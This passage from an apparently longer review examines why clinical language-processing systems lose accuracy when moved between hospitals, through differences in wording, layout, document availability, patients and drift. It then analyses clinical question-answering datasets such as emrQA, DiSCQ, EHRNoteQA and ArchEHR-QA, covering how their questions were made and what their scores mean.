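| Mitral valve area | 11 | absent | 48 | absent |

Some of the failures came from vocabulary. Weill Cornell's reports always used "peak aortic gradient" for a measurement that the program's dictionary listed under other names, so the program never found it. Northwestern's tables had "LV Size-end systole", which is neither the full term nor the usual abbreviation, LVESD. Short abbreviations caused false matches. The program used "ava" to find aortic valve area, but in MIMIC-III it also matched the beginning of "available".

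Local phrasing can matter as much as vocabulary. Doctors at Mayo often wrote "Mitral valve sclerosis without stenosis", meaning the valve had thickened but not narrowed. The program should have recorded that there was no stenosis, but the phrase didn't fit its patterns. This wording accounted for 58% of its misses for mitral stenosis and 47% of those for aortic stenosis.

The program's recall for ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out at each beat, was only 55% at Mayo, compared with between 91% and 99% at the other sites. Many Mayo reports had a semicolon in place of a colon, as in "Calculated left ventricular ejection fraction; 65 %", and Adekkanattu and colleagues attribute roughly half of the misses to this. Fixing it would therefore raise recall to about 78%, still well below the other sites.

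The VA had developed the program on varied documents from thousands of its points of care, but the program evidently still could not handle semicolons.

### Headings, tables and templates

Hospitals also lay out their notes differently. Weill Cornell printed many measurements in a table that gave the patient's value and then a reference value, as in "Aortic Valve Area 1.1 > 2.4 cm2". If nobody had measured the valve, only the reference value appeared, and the program reported it as the patient's own. It made this mistake with the mitral valve area in 94% of reports, so its precision was 6% despite 100% recall. The error is serious because it makes an unmeasured valve appear normal.

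Yet the program had near-perfect scores for the dimensions of the left ventricle in the same reports, because its patterns happened to fit the tables that listed them. It did badly on these dimensions at the other centres. Mayo's tables fitted the patterns so poorly that the team left them out of the evaluation, and including them would probably have lowered Mayo's scores.

Neural networks can depend on layout too, usually through the software that prepares their input. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, moved BERT-type models from the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) to the University of Michigan. The models read notes about patients with epilepsy, classify whether the patient is seizure-free, and mark any text that gives the frequency of seizures or the date of the last one. They can process only a limited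 amount of text, so the pipeline at Penn first finds the section headed "History of Present Illness" or "Interval History" and keeps 1,506 characters of it.

Some Michigan notes had no such headings. The team changed the preparation step to look for phrases such as "the patient was last seen" and, if it found none, to take the beginning of the note. With this change, 85% of the extracted passages contained all the necessary information. The other 15% lacked some of it, and a better model could not have recovered what was missing.

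Record software also adds its own templates. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* gives examples of how three products recorded whether patients could look after themselves. At one institution, GE Centricity produced a sentence saying that the patient "reports being able to complete the following tasks on their own", followed by a list. After the institution moved to Epic, notes could contain "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". A program that processes one sentence at a time separates the "No" from the question and may wrongly record that the patient has difficulty. At a second institution, Cerner produced lines such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance". This is the therapist's target, which a program could mistake for the patient's current condition.

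### Copied and stock text

Doctors often copy an earlier note into a new one and edit it. Xie and colleagues report that this copying brought outdated or contradictory information into their notes and affected their models. For example, a June note might still contain "last seizure in January" from an earlier visit, even though the doctor has added that the patient had a seizure last week. Only the newer date is right, but a system built at a hospital where doctors seldom copy notes would have had little chance to learn which to prefer.

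Some hospitals also put standard advice for patients into the notes. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-year pilot in the eMERGE network, a group of US institutions that share programs for finding patients with particular diseases. The network added language processing to six such programs, and at some sites general educational material in the notes unexpectedly lowered performance. This could happen because a leaflet on eczema, for example, names the disease and its symptoms whether or not the patient has them.

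### Finding the documents

A system can also fail because it never receives the right documents. The eMERGE programs might call for "radiology notes", but the hospitals had no existing category that matched, so staff had to go through their local document types and decide which ones counted. They had similar trouble with the names of departments and note sections. If a site overlooks a document type, the system misses every fact recorded only there, and it looks as if the system misread the notes.

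Paper records cause the same problem. At one site that tested the program for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema, many dermatology records were on paper and nobody had converted them to text, so the program missed many patients. Across the pilot, adding language processing still raised recall for this disease from 51–54% to 63–75%, depending on the site or subtype. Electronic records aren't always available as text either. Mayo kept its echocardiogram reports as PDF files from 2012, and Adekkanattu and colleagues needed custom software to extract the text.

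Notes can also arrive late. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (Ye, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) tested two influenza detectors, one built at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) and the other at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, at both places. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen influenza patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without influenza, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the day a patient arrived at the emergency department, the first note was available for 59.6% of visits at UPMC but only 38.2% at Intermountain. UPMC's detector had an AUC that day of 0.80 at UPMC and 0.65 at Intermountain. One day later, 94.4% of Intermountain's visits had a note and the AUC there was 0.92. Anyone who had compared the hospitals only on the first day would have mistaken the effect of late notes for a weakness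 in the software.

The number of notes per visit affects systems that rely on counts. UPMC had about two notes per emergency visit and Intermountain 1.2, so a program that counts mentions of a symptom would tend to get higher totals at UPMC for equally ill patients. The new version of eMERGE's program for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease raised overall recall from 38% to 54%, but it performed worse at the second site. Pacheco and colleagues suspect this was because of how its machine-learning model used counts.

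### Different patients

A second hospital may also treat different illnesses and injuries. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, trained a model to assign codes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which records the type and severity of an injury. Its input was mainly the diagnosis, plus details such as a description of the injury and its cause. They trained it on 10,827 records from Daping Hospital in Chongqing, dated 2013 to 2022. Its accuracy was 0.897 on 2,389 later records from Daping and 0.713 on 244 records from the Chongqing Emergency Center, another hospital in the same city.

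The error rate rose from about 10% to 29%, so Tang and colleagues are generous in calling this a slight decrease and a sign of strong generalisation. The external sample is small, but its margin of error is only about six points either way, so chance cannot explain the drop.

Traffic crashes caused 17% of the injuries in the later Daping records and 44% of those at the Emergency Center, while falls caused 58% and 41%. This difference in patients probably explains only a small part of the loss in accuracy. Crashes and blunt injuries together made up 20% of the Daping test records and 53% of the external ones. If the model made mistakes twice as often on these injuries as on others, and its error rate on each kind were the same at both hospitals, the new mix would lower accuracy to about 0.87. Even if all its errors at Daping had involved a crash or blunt injury, accuracy would fall to 0.73,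 still slightly above the measured figure. A finer breakdown by type of injury might explain more of the loss.

The wording of diagnoses is another likely cause. Without the diagnosis, the model's accuracy at Daping fell to 0.603, whereas removing the description of the injury hardly affected it. Because the model depends so heavily on the diagnosis field, any difference in how doctors fill it in could affect performance. Tang and colleagues also note that coding depends on judgement and can vary between institutions, so some of the apparent errors may be answer shift.

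### Change over time within one hospital

A hospital's notes also change while a system is in use, which is often called drift. All three institutions in the functional status study replaced their record software with Epic in 2017 or 2018. A program tuned to the templates of 2015 would have had to process new ones a few years later, even at the same hospital.

Smaller changes to notes can also harm performance. Ye and colleagues mention renamed sections and new pre-formatted questions that contain the symptoms of a disease. If a hospital adds a screening form with the words "fever" and "cough" to every emergency note, an influenza detector that doesn't handle the answers properly will record both symptoms for every patient. Ye and colleagues recommend monitoring performance continuously, because it can be hard to work out afterwards which change in the notes caused a decline.

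Performance doesn't always fall much over time. The injury model reached an accuracy of 0.897 on records written up to 18 months after its training data ended. It did much worse at the Emergency Center, across the city, but those records date from September and October 2023, within the same period, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference between the two hospitals. The influenza detectors also did well at their own hospitals on visits from the year after their training data, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.95.

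None of these studies compared one system's scores on notes written before and after a change of record software. That comparison would be the most direct way to measure the effect of a new template, and without it any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

### Why only one influenza detector lost accuracy

When UPMC and Intermountain exchanged detectors, the two detectors did not perform equally well. Each detector has a parser, which uses hand-written rules to pick out findings such as cough and fever, and a Bayesian network, a statistical model that turns the findings into a probability of influenza. The two teams wrote their rules from local notes and were not allowed to communicate. In *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability*, Ferraro, Ye and colleagues (2017) tested the parsers separately on 200 annotated notes from each health system. The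 table combines their parser scores with the AUCs from Ye and colleagues.

| | At Intermountain | At UPMC |
|---|---|---|
| Intermountain's detector, AUC | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Intermountain's parser, recall / precision | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.80 |
| UPMC's detector, AUC | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| UPMC's parser, recall / precision | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.80 |

Intermountain's parser first divided a note into sections and had many rules that applied only within particular ones. UPMC's generally applied its rules to the whole note. Ye and colleagues think it very likely that notes at Intermountain and UPMC had different section names and formats, so that most of the section rules didn't work at UPMC. The scores fit this explanation, because a rule does nothing if its section heading is missing, which lowers recall without changing precision. The section rules had also gained little on Intermountain's own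 notes, where UPMC's parser came close to Intermountain's in recall and had better precision.

When Ye and colleagues then replaced Intermountain's parser with UPMC's in the transferred detector, its AUC at UPMC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. When they kept Intermountain's parser and retrained only the Bayesian network on UPMC visits, the AUC fell to 0.84. The network could not recover symptoms that the parser had missed.

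The recall of UPMC's parser also fell at the other hospital, from 0.73 to 0.67, but the detector that used it performed almost as well. This is probably because notes on influenza patients contain several clues to the disease, so a detector can miss one and still rank the patient correctly. Ye and colleagues trained a network for each pairing of parser and hospital, and all four networks used cough, reported fever, an order for a nasal swab and a positive influenza test.

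The positive test is a somewhat suspect clue, because the researchers also used laboratory tests to decide who had influenza. A note that reports the result almost reveals the diagnosis, at any hospital. But the parsers cannot have found the result in most notes, because the detectors were much worse at distinguishing influenza from similar illnesses in patients who had tested negative. On this harder task, UPMC's detector scored 0.77 at UPMC and 0.75 at Intermountain, where the local detector scored 0.70. Intermountain's detector scored only 0.62 at UPMC.

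Differences in testing may have affected the comparison slightly. Intermountain tested 3.5% of emergency patients for influenza and UPMC tested 0.8%, so UPMC's "non-influenza" group probably contained more undiagnosed cases, which would make any detector look worse there. This can't be the main explanation, because UPMC's own detector reached 0.95 on the same patients.

### Why seizure dates moved better than seizure freedom

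The epilepsy models' performance also fell more on some tasks than on others. On 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at Michigan, agreement with the human reviewer on whether the patient was seizure-free was 0.12 lower than at Penn. Agreement on the two text-marking tasks fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 and from 0.88 to 0.87.

The tasks themselves are probably part of the reason. A phrase like "3 seizures in the last 6 months" looks much the same in any hospital, and the model only has to find it. To classify a patient as seizure-free, the model must decide whether there has been a seizure in the past year or since the last visit, whichever is more recent. A note might say that the patient has had no events since a change of medication, but that her husband noticed two odd spells last month. The model then has to interpret the whole passage to classify her.

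Xie and colleagues measured how closely each Penn test note resembled the training notes, scoring the key sentences and the text around them separately. Success at classification depended more on the similarity of the surrounding text, while success at marking text depended more on the similarity of the key sentences. They could not repeat the analysis at Michigan because privacy rules prevented them from bringing the two sets of notes together. Within Penn, moving from specialists' notes to those of other neurologists reduced agreement on classification by 0.17, more than the move to Michigan did.

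The text-marking result, however, is weaker than it looks. Only 33 of the 100 Michigan notes gave a seizure frequency, so a system that never marked any text would have agreed with the reviewer 67% of the time. If all the pipeline's errors were in those 33 notes, it found the right text in only about two-thirds of them. This is plausible, because on notes by non-specialists at Penn, the models remained good at recognising that there was no answer but got worse at finding answers that existed.

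The scoring at Michigan was also looser. Nobody had annotated the notes beforehand, so one author read the pipeline's output and judged whether it agreed with each note. A reviewer who sees an answer first may accept it more readily than one who must first write their own. With 100 notes, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so a real loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

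### Which identifying details transfer

De-identification is useful for comparing kinds of information because one model has to find many kinds in the same notes. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, to label about 13,000 Stanford notes, then trained a much smaller model on the labelled notes. They tested the smaller model on SHIELD, a separate and deliberately varied set of 1,381 Stanford notes, and on the 2014 i2b2 notes from Partners.

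They measured recall in two ways. The stricter measure counts an item, such as a complete address, only if the model marks at least 80% of it. The other counts each token separately.

| | Items, SHIELD | Items, i2b2 | Tokens, SHIELD | Tokens, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Doctors' names | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Patients' names | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
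| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Record and other ID numbers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Hospital names | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Other locations | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Ages | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Posada and colleagues conclude that detection of dates, ID numbers and phone numbers transfers reliably, while detection of hospital names and locations does not. The i2b2 results support this for dates, which have only a few common formats, but not for phone numbers or ID numbers. The model missed 44% of the phone numbers in i2b2 and more than a third of the ID numbers. ID numbers also had the largest fall in token recall, perhaps because each institution formats them differently.

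Hospital names transferred badly, as one would expect, since a model trained at Stanford has seen few of the names in Boston notes. But the drop was much smaller when measured by token than by whole name, so the model often found part of a name. Two older models trained on radiology reports found 87% and 84% of the hospital names in i2b2, although with many false alarms, so a model trained elsewhere can evidently learn to recognise them.

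Much of the loss for locations may not be real, because the prompt that Posada and colleagues gave Gemini treated a full address as one item, while i2b2 labels the street, city, state and postcode separately. A single correct prediction could then leave several reference items unmatched. Token-level recall for locations fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Posada and colleagues also attribute the near-zero score for ages to a difference in definition, and the token-level recall of 0.86 supports this explanation.

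A third test, on 46,313 radiology reports from Stanford's AIMI Center, gave the most extreme results. The model found 99% of phone numbers, 96% of ID numbers, 94% of dates and 2% of hospital names. The hospital figure means very little because the researchers had converted AIMI's "vendor" label to "hospital" and its "hospital" label to "location" to put all the datasets on one scheme. The model's hospital predictions were therefore compared with labels for vendors, a mismatch Posada and colleagues acknowledge.

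### Systems that moved with little loss

The VA program scored at least 90 for aortic regurgitation everywhere it was tested. Reports tend to state this finding in a short standard sentence, such as "no aortic regurgitation", which leaves little room for wording to vary between hospitals. Even a simple rule can work across hospitals if doctors word the finding the same way.

An asthma program from the Mayo Clinic also did well at a hospital in another state. *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma* reports that 89% of the children the program identified there had asthma, and 97% of those it ruled out did not. The program may have been adapted to that hospital first, though. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* describes adapting it to Sanford Children's Hospital, with 298 of the 595 children in the sample set aside for training. If both papers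 describe the same test, the good result includes the benefit of local adjustment. Magoc and colleagues (2023) also moved an Indiana system for extracting social factors to Florida with little loss in performance.

Ye and colleagues describe an earlier model for finding patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUC was 0.97 at Partners, where it was developed, 0.92 at Northwestern and 0.95 at Vanderbilt, even though the three used different language software. The disease being chronic probably helps, as influenza's several clues did, because it comes up in many notes over the years and the software can miss some of them and still identify the patient. The developers also noticed that the number of findings extracted varied between institutions, and they corrected for this using the total number of billing codes in each patient's record.

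## Question sets: what clinicians ask and what datasets contain

The question distribution, the factor *p*(question | note) in the earlier equation, describes which questions people ask about a given note, how they word them and how often they ask them.

Questions can differ in more than their topic. With the note about Mr. Alvarez's blood-pressure drugs, the same question can be worded as "What dose of hydrochlorothiazide is he on?" or "HCTZ dose?". "How many blood-pressure drugs does he take?" needs more reasoning, because the system must know what both drugs are for and then count them. Some questions, such as whether he has ever had a heart attack, have no answer in the note.

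A different mix of questions can change the overall score, just as a different mix of notes can. *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018) gives one neural network's exact-match scores on three types of question. The network scored 55.3% on when a patient stopped a drug, 32.2% on the reason for a test, and 12.6% on which problems a treatment improved, worsened or caused. It would score 49% overall on a dataset with these types in the proportions 80:10:10, but 19% if the proportions were 10:10:80.

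### What clinicians ask

*Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (Lehman, Lialin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which paediatricians took an average of 8.3 minutes to find the answer to one question.

To find out what doctors want from patients' records, Pampari and colleagues collected 6,687 questions from three sources. Of these, 976 came from a poll of physicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 15 were typical questions from an observational study, and 5,696 came from medical experts who had gone through 71 patients' records. *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018) describes what is evidently the same set of 5,696, and its experts were eleven medical students. So about 85% of the questions were written by medical students for a research project, and very few came from observing doctors at work.

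After Pampari and colleagues had grouped the questions by form, the most common subjects were test results (11%), drugs for a problem (9%) and whether the patient had a problem (8%). The many less common subjects included doses, responses to treatment and causes. Many questions also included a time constraint, such as the date of a test. The percentages are a poor guide to how often each subject comes up because they count distinct forms of question, so a question that many doctors ask in the same words may count no more than one asked only once.

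Lehman and colleagues tried to get more natural questions. Ten medical experts, from senior students to practising doctors, read discharge summaries from MIMIC-III as if they were taking over each patient's care. They wrote down any question that occurred to them and marked the words that had prompted it. The resulting dataset, DiSCQ, has 2,029 questions on 114 summaries. The questions are often very short. The word "hypothyroidism" in a list of past illnesses, for example, prompted "Maintenance medications?". In a sample of 100 questions, 46% made sense on their own, while the rest needed the words that prompted them or the whole sentence.

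The experts also paid attention to different things. About half the summaries had two readers, and their agreement on which words prompted a question was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lehman and colleagues expected some disagreement, since notes repeat information and different words can prompt the same question. They also suggest that if most experts considered a piece of information important, the summary would probably already contain it. Even so, a dataset built from one or two doctors' questions could miss much of what others would ask.

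One of the researchers, a physician, judged where a doctor would look for the answers to 100 of the questions: the notes alone for 56, structured data such as tables of test results for 20, both for 21, and a source outside the record for only three.

But looking in the record often doesn't produce an answer. A model trained on emrQA fully answered 7.5% of the experts' questions and partly answered another 15%. Lehman and colleagues then checked 50 of the questions it had failed on and found answers in the record to 36% of them. Together, these figures suggest that only about half of the questions have even a partial answer in the record. A system for doctors therefore needs to recognise when there is no answer, which it cannot learn from a dataset of only answerable questions.

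### How emrQA turns labels into questions

Pampari and colleagues built a large dataset by reusing the labels that experts had already added to the i2b2 notes, so doctors did not have to find hundreds of thousands of answers.

They first turned the collected questions into templates. A program, MetaMap, found the medical terms in each question and replaced them with blanks, so "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of |medication|?". Experts corrected the resulting templates, roughly 2,000 of them, which left 680. A physician then gave each template a logical form, a symbolic expression of the information needed to answer the question. The one for dosage is MedicationEvent(|medication|)[dosage=x], where x is the missing fact. There were 94 logical forms, so each covers about seven differently worded templates on average.

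The labels then supply both the question and its answer. If an i2b2 annotator marked "nitroglycerin" as a drug and "40mg" as its dose, the software puts "nitroglycerin" into the blank and looks up where the dose appears. It returns the whole line of the note as the answer, because Pampari and colleagues thought doctors would need the context.

Yue and colleagues give an example of a flawed answer in emrQA. One note records that a patient was switched from the antibiotic clindamycin to another, Flagyl. The label on "Flagyl" produced the question "Has this patient ever been on Flagyl?". A good answer would be "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but a line break splits that sentence in the note. The emrQA answer omits "Clindamycin was changed to" and includes the irrelevant "By discharge, the patient was afebrile".

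The method also changes the question distribution. The collected questions included "How much does the patient smoke?", but emrQA has no answer to it because no i2b2 label gives the amount. Only 53% of the question types have answers. How often a type appears depends on what the i2b2 annotators labelled, and the medication challenge supplies 56% of the question–answer pairs. Unlike DiSCQ, these pairs include no unanswered questions.

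### Over a million questions from 219 templates

Yue and colleagues analysed emrQA's two largest subsets, Medication and Relation. Relation is named after the i2b2 labels that link problems, tests and treatments.

| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 222,957 | 904,592 |
| Templates | 80 | 139 |
| Notes | 261 | 423 |
| Average note length, in tokens | 1,063 | 889 |
| Questions per template | 2,787 | 6,508 |
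| Questions per note | 854 | 2,139 |

The total is 1,127,549 questions from 219 templates and at most 684 notes. The Relation subset has more than two questions for every token in its notes.

These numbers come from multiplying labels by templates. If a note has 30 labelled drugs and 20 templates apply to each, the software generates 600 questions. Many of them are paraphrases with the same answer. For example, "How was the |problem| managed?" and "How was the patient's |problem| treated?" give two training examples that differ only slightly in wording.

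Reported sizes of emrQA vary widely. Pampari and colleagues give 455,837 question–answer pairs for the whole dataset, including 141,243 from the relations data. *CliniQG4QA* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with 967,514 pairs on 420 notes, while *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists 73,111 questions on 303 notes. The differences presumably come from which subsets each team included and how many paraphrases it kept. Such choices can change the dataset's size several-fold without any doctor writing a new question.

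The paraphrases are also fairly similar to one another. Pampari and colleagues compared templates with the same meaning by their Jaccard score, the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The average was 0.72, so two paraphrases typically have most of their words in common, although they call this score low and take it as a sign of variety.

Even these small differences in wording can affect performance. Pampari and colleagues trained a network to convert questions into logical forms and split the data in two ways. The network was right on 42.7% of test questions when paraphrases of the same request could appear in both training and test data, with different drugs or diseases filled in. Its accuracy fell to 22.4% when the test questions came from templates absent from the training data. The accuracy of a simple program that looked for an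 identical template fell from 31.6% to 0.3%. The requests and the kind of notes were the same in both tests, so most of the loss probably came from wording.

### What the large numbers conceal

Yue and colleagues examined 50 question–answer pairs from each subset, chosen so that no two had the same answer. The answer contained the key phrase of the question in 96% of the Medication sample and all of the Relation sample, because the software copies "Flagyl" from the note into the question and then returns the line it came from. A system can therefore answer many of these questions by finding lines that share a word with the question. A doctor who hasn't seen the note might well write "metronidazole", the drug's generic name, and a million questions copied from notes in this way would give a system little practice at matching the two names.

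Two studies disagree about how difficult emrQA is. Pampari and colleagues examined 105 questions and judged that 39% required medical or general knowledge. Yue and colleagues examined 100 errors by DocReader, a neural network from 2017, and thought that only 2% might be due to missing knowledge. Both may be right, because a system can select the correct line by matching a word, even when a person would need medical knowledge to understand why that line answers the question.

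Most of the questions were redundant. Yue and colleagues trained DocReader on random samples of the questions about each note. With 20% of the Medication questions or 5% of the Relation questions, it did about as well as with all of them. Those samples come to about 31,000 questions each, so the other 714,000 or so in the two training sets added almost nothing.

The samples still included questions on every training note (182 notes in one subset and 296 in the other), so the experiment shows that adding more questions from the same templates about the same notes is of little use. It doesn't show that fewer notes would be enough. It also doesn't show that 31,000 questions are enough for other wordings and topics, because the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, and emrQA-trained models did much worse on new questions about MIMIC-III notes.

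emrQA's answers had problems too. Yue and colleagues compared them with answers that medical experts marked for the sampled questions. The two were identical for 92% of Relation questions but only 26% (13 of 50) of Medication questions, although the Medication answers usually overlapped (F1 of 74.7). The main cause of the mismatches was line breaks like the one in the Flagyl example. A larger dataset wouldn't fix this, because the software makes the same mistake every time and a network would only learn to imitate it.

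A system that always answered as the experts did would therefore fail about three-quarters of the Medication questions by exact match. DocReader's exact match was 25.7, almost the same as the experts'. Yue and colleagues attribute 90% of the errors they examined to the dataset. In most of these, DocReader had found the key information but marked a slightly different stretch of text. In others, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong or incomplete.

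The F1 scores on the test sets leave similarly little room for improvement:

| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts (50 questions each) | 74.7 | 95.4 |
| DocReader | 70.5 | 94.9 |
| BioBERT | 70.0 | 92.6 |
| ClinicalBERT | 69.1 | 93.1 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 92.4 |

The BERT models were newer and had learned from far more text, but none beat DocReader. Yue and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text was unsuitable or too small, that the notes were too long for BERT, or that the questions were so simple that a smaller network could learn the patterns. To test the effect of length, they cut each note to the section with the answer, about 100 words on average. Both DocReader and ClinicalBERT improved on Medication, but DocReader still led by 77.1 to 75.8, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Simple questions are a more likely one. When a basic model already scores within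 a few points of the experts, a better model has little room to improve, and we cannot use the dataset to tell which model understands clinical notes better.

Researchers have continued to use emrQA anyway. In *Clinical QA 2.0*, Pattnayak, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a version of ClinicalBERT on it and reported a 2.2% improvement in F1. They cite its 455,837 pairs and describe its question types as diverse. They also say they sorted the questions by the medical terms in the answers, which gave 141,243 about diagnoses and 255,908 about medications. These counts exactly match the sizes of emrQA's relations and medications subsets, so the categories seem to reflect a question's source i2b2 challenge more than its subject. If so, a model could learn to predict the category partly from the question's template.

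### Where later datasets got their questions

Later datasets are much smaller and differ in how their questions were obtained. The most recent is ArchEHR-QA, which researchers at the US National Library of Medicine built from patients' questions and used for public competitions in 2025 and 2026.

| Dataset | Questions | Clinical text | Who or what wrote the questions | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
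| CliniQG4QA | 1,287 | 36 notes | Mostly software trained on emrQA | Questions the note cannot answer |
| DiSCQ | 2,029 | 114 summaries | Experts imagining a handover | Reference answers |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | 1,659 summaries | GPT-4, with edits by clinicians | Questions the notes cannot answer |
| ArchEHR-QA (2026) | 167 | 167 excerpts | People posting on a health forum | The posters' own records |

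All four datasets use MIMIC notes, so their questions differ but their notes come from the same hospital. None of them can be used to test how a system handles new questions about a new hospital's notes.

CliniQG4QA trained question-writing software on emrQA and ran it on MIMIC-III notes. Clinical experts kept 975 of the software's questions and wrote 312 themselves. They could ask anything that the note answered. Lehman and colleagues checked 100 questions from each source and found that 96 of the software's and 54 of the experts' were emrQA templates with the blanks filled in. They suspect that someone had chosen the answers in advance. A simpler explanation is that the experts saw the software's questions as examples, which could easily have influenced their wording.

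Only 22 of 100 questions from DiSCQ fitted an emrQA template. Of these, 17 matched templates that consist of just a problem or a test and a question mark, such as "Hypothyroidism?", and only five matched anything more specific. When other experts judged the questions without knowing who or what had written them, they found 80.5% of the human-written ones clear, relevant, clinically useful and not already answered in the same sentence.

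DiSCQ has no reference answers, so someone with medical training must check each answer a system gives. Its questions may also differ from those of a doctor who must make a decision that day, because the experts who wrote them were not treating the patients.

### Questions drafted by GPT-4

EHRNoteQA has reference answers and includes questions that require several notes. Kweon and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to three discharge summaries for each of 1,000 patients and asked it to write a question, an answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians removed 38 questions that they considered clinically unimportant or thought a doctor would not ask, and revised 206 of the rest. About 79% of the final questions therefore have GPT-4's original wording.

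The topics are broader than emrQA's but still uneven. Treatment features in 64% of the questions, vital signs in 3% and instructions to the patient in 3%. GPT-4 chose most of the topics, so these figures may not match what doctors ask. It also wrote each question with access to the answer. The dataset excludes patients with more than about 7,000 tokens of summaries. They make up roughly 30% of the patients in MIMIC-IV and are probably the ones whose records take longest to search.

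In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 chose the right option for 97.2% of questions on shorter records and 95.2% on longer ones. When it had to write the answer itself, it scored 91.3% and 89.6%. GPT-4 had helped write the test and graded the answers, which may have favoured it, but Llama 3 70B was close behind with 94.3% and 91.9% on multiple choice. Because these scores are so high, the test is of little use for comparing the stronger models released since.

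Kweon and colleagues also tested whether their dataset, EHRNoteQA, could predict how well a model answers doctors' questions. Three clinicians marked 19 models' answers to 300 DiSCQ questions. Model rankings on EHRNoteQA's written-answer version had an average correlation of 0.79 with the clinicians' rankings, compared with 0.67 for emrQA and 0.52 for CliniQG4QA. A set of medical exam questions with no patient notes reached 0.71, so emrQA predicted the clinicians' rankings no better than a test of textbook knowledge did. With only 19 models, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The clinicians' rankings correlated with one another at between 0.85 and 0.95, although each clinician had marked different questions.

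### Questions from patients

The questions in ArchEHR-QA come from people who wrote to a public health forum. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, selected posts about recent hospital stays. For each post, they used a search program to find ten discharge summaries of patients with similar conditions, then picked by hand those that could help answer the question. They edited details of the post to fit the summary, for instance by changing "mother" to "father". Clinicians wrote a short version of each question and an answer of about 75 words. Each sentence of the note is labelled as essential to the answer, supplementary or irrelevant.

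In one case, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father's aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The clinician's version is "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?". The note says that the aneurysm had ruptured. Both the concern and the note are real, but the note is about a different patient, so nobody asked this question about it. Matching questions to notes also favours questions that the note can help with, although the ArchEHR-QA organisers say that it may not answer them in full.

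Patients and clinicians word the same request very differently. In the original set of 134 cases, the patients' posts averaged 91.3 words and the clinicians' versions 10.5. A system trained on short clinical questions would therefore have to work out what the patient wants to know before answering.

The 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition made this one of four tasks. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, explains the scoring, and *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

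| Task | Score | Best result | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words | Average of four measures of similarity to the clinician's version | 31.2 | 47 |
| Find the sentences needed for an answer | F1 | 63.7 | 47 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | Average of six measures of similarity to the clinician's answer | 36.3 | 47 |
| Match each sentence of the clinician's answer to its evidence | F1 | 81.5 | 147 |

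The scores of 31.2 and 36.3 measure how closely the outputs resemble one clinician's text. A correct answer that is worded differently can score poorly, so the scores don't mean that about two-thirds of the outputs were wrong. It is hard to say how much room for improvement remains without knowing how a second clinician would score on the same cases.

The two F1 scores are easier to interpret. Systems were much better at finding the evidence for an answer they already had than at deciding which sentences were needed to answer a question. The second task was hard partly because the labels separate essential sentences from supplementary ones. The winning system, from Majeedi and colleagues, scored 63.7. Its precision was 60.2% when only essential sentences counted as correct and 77.8% when supplementary ones counted too, so about 44% of the sentences it wrongly selected under the stricter count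 were supplementary. Human reviewers of the original dataset also had trouble with this distinction, and their most common correction was to change "essential" to "supplementary". The winning system used GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better. The top six teams were within three points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably on 47 cases.

The 2025 competition shows how much a ranking can depend on the reference answers. Teams wrote an answer and cited sentences from the note, and their overall score was the average of a citation score and a text-similarity score. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, first scored the text against the questions and the essential note sentences. They later used the clinicians' answers instead and revised the sentence labels. The best overall score fell from 53.7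 to 46.9, and DMIS Lab dropped from first to nineteenth with 34.1.

The questions, the notes and the systems' outputs had not changed, so this was purely answer shift. DMIS Lab's citation score fell only from 58.6 to 52.8, while its text score fell from 48.8 to 15.4. The drop in text score accounts for about 85% of its overall loss. Its answers probably stayed close to the wording of the notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman had seen the same effect in their own tests of a simple program that copied sentences from the note. It got the highest text scores when the note was the reference, but did worse than the language models on most measures when the reference was a clinician's answer.

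## Three tests of emrQA-trained models on MIMIC-III notes

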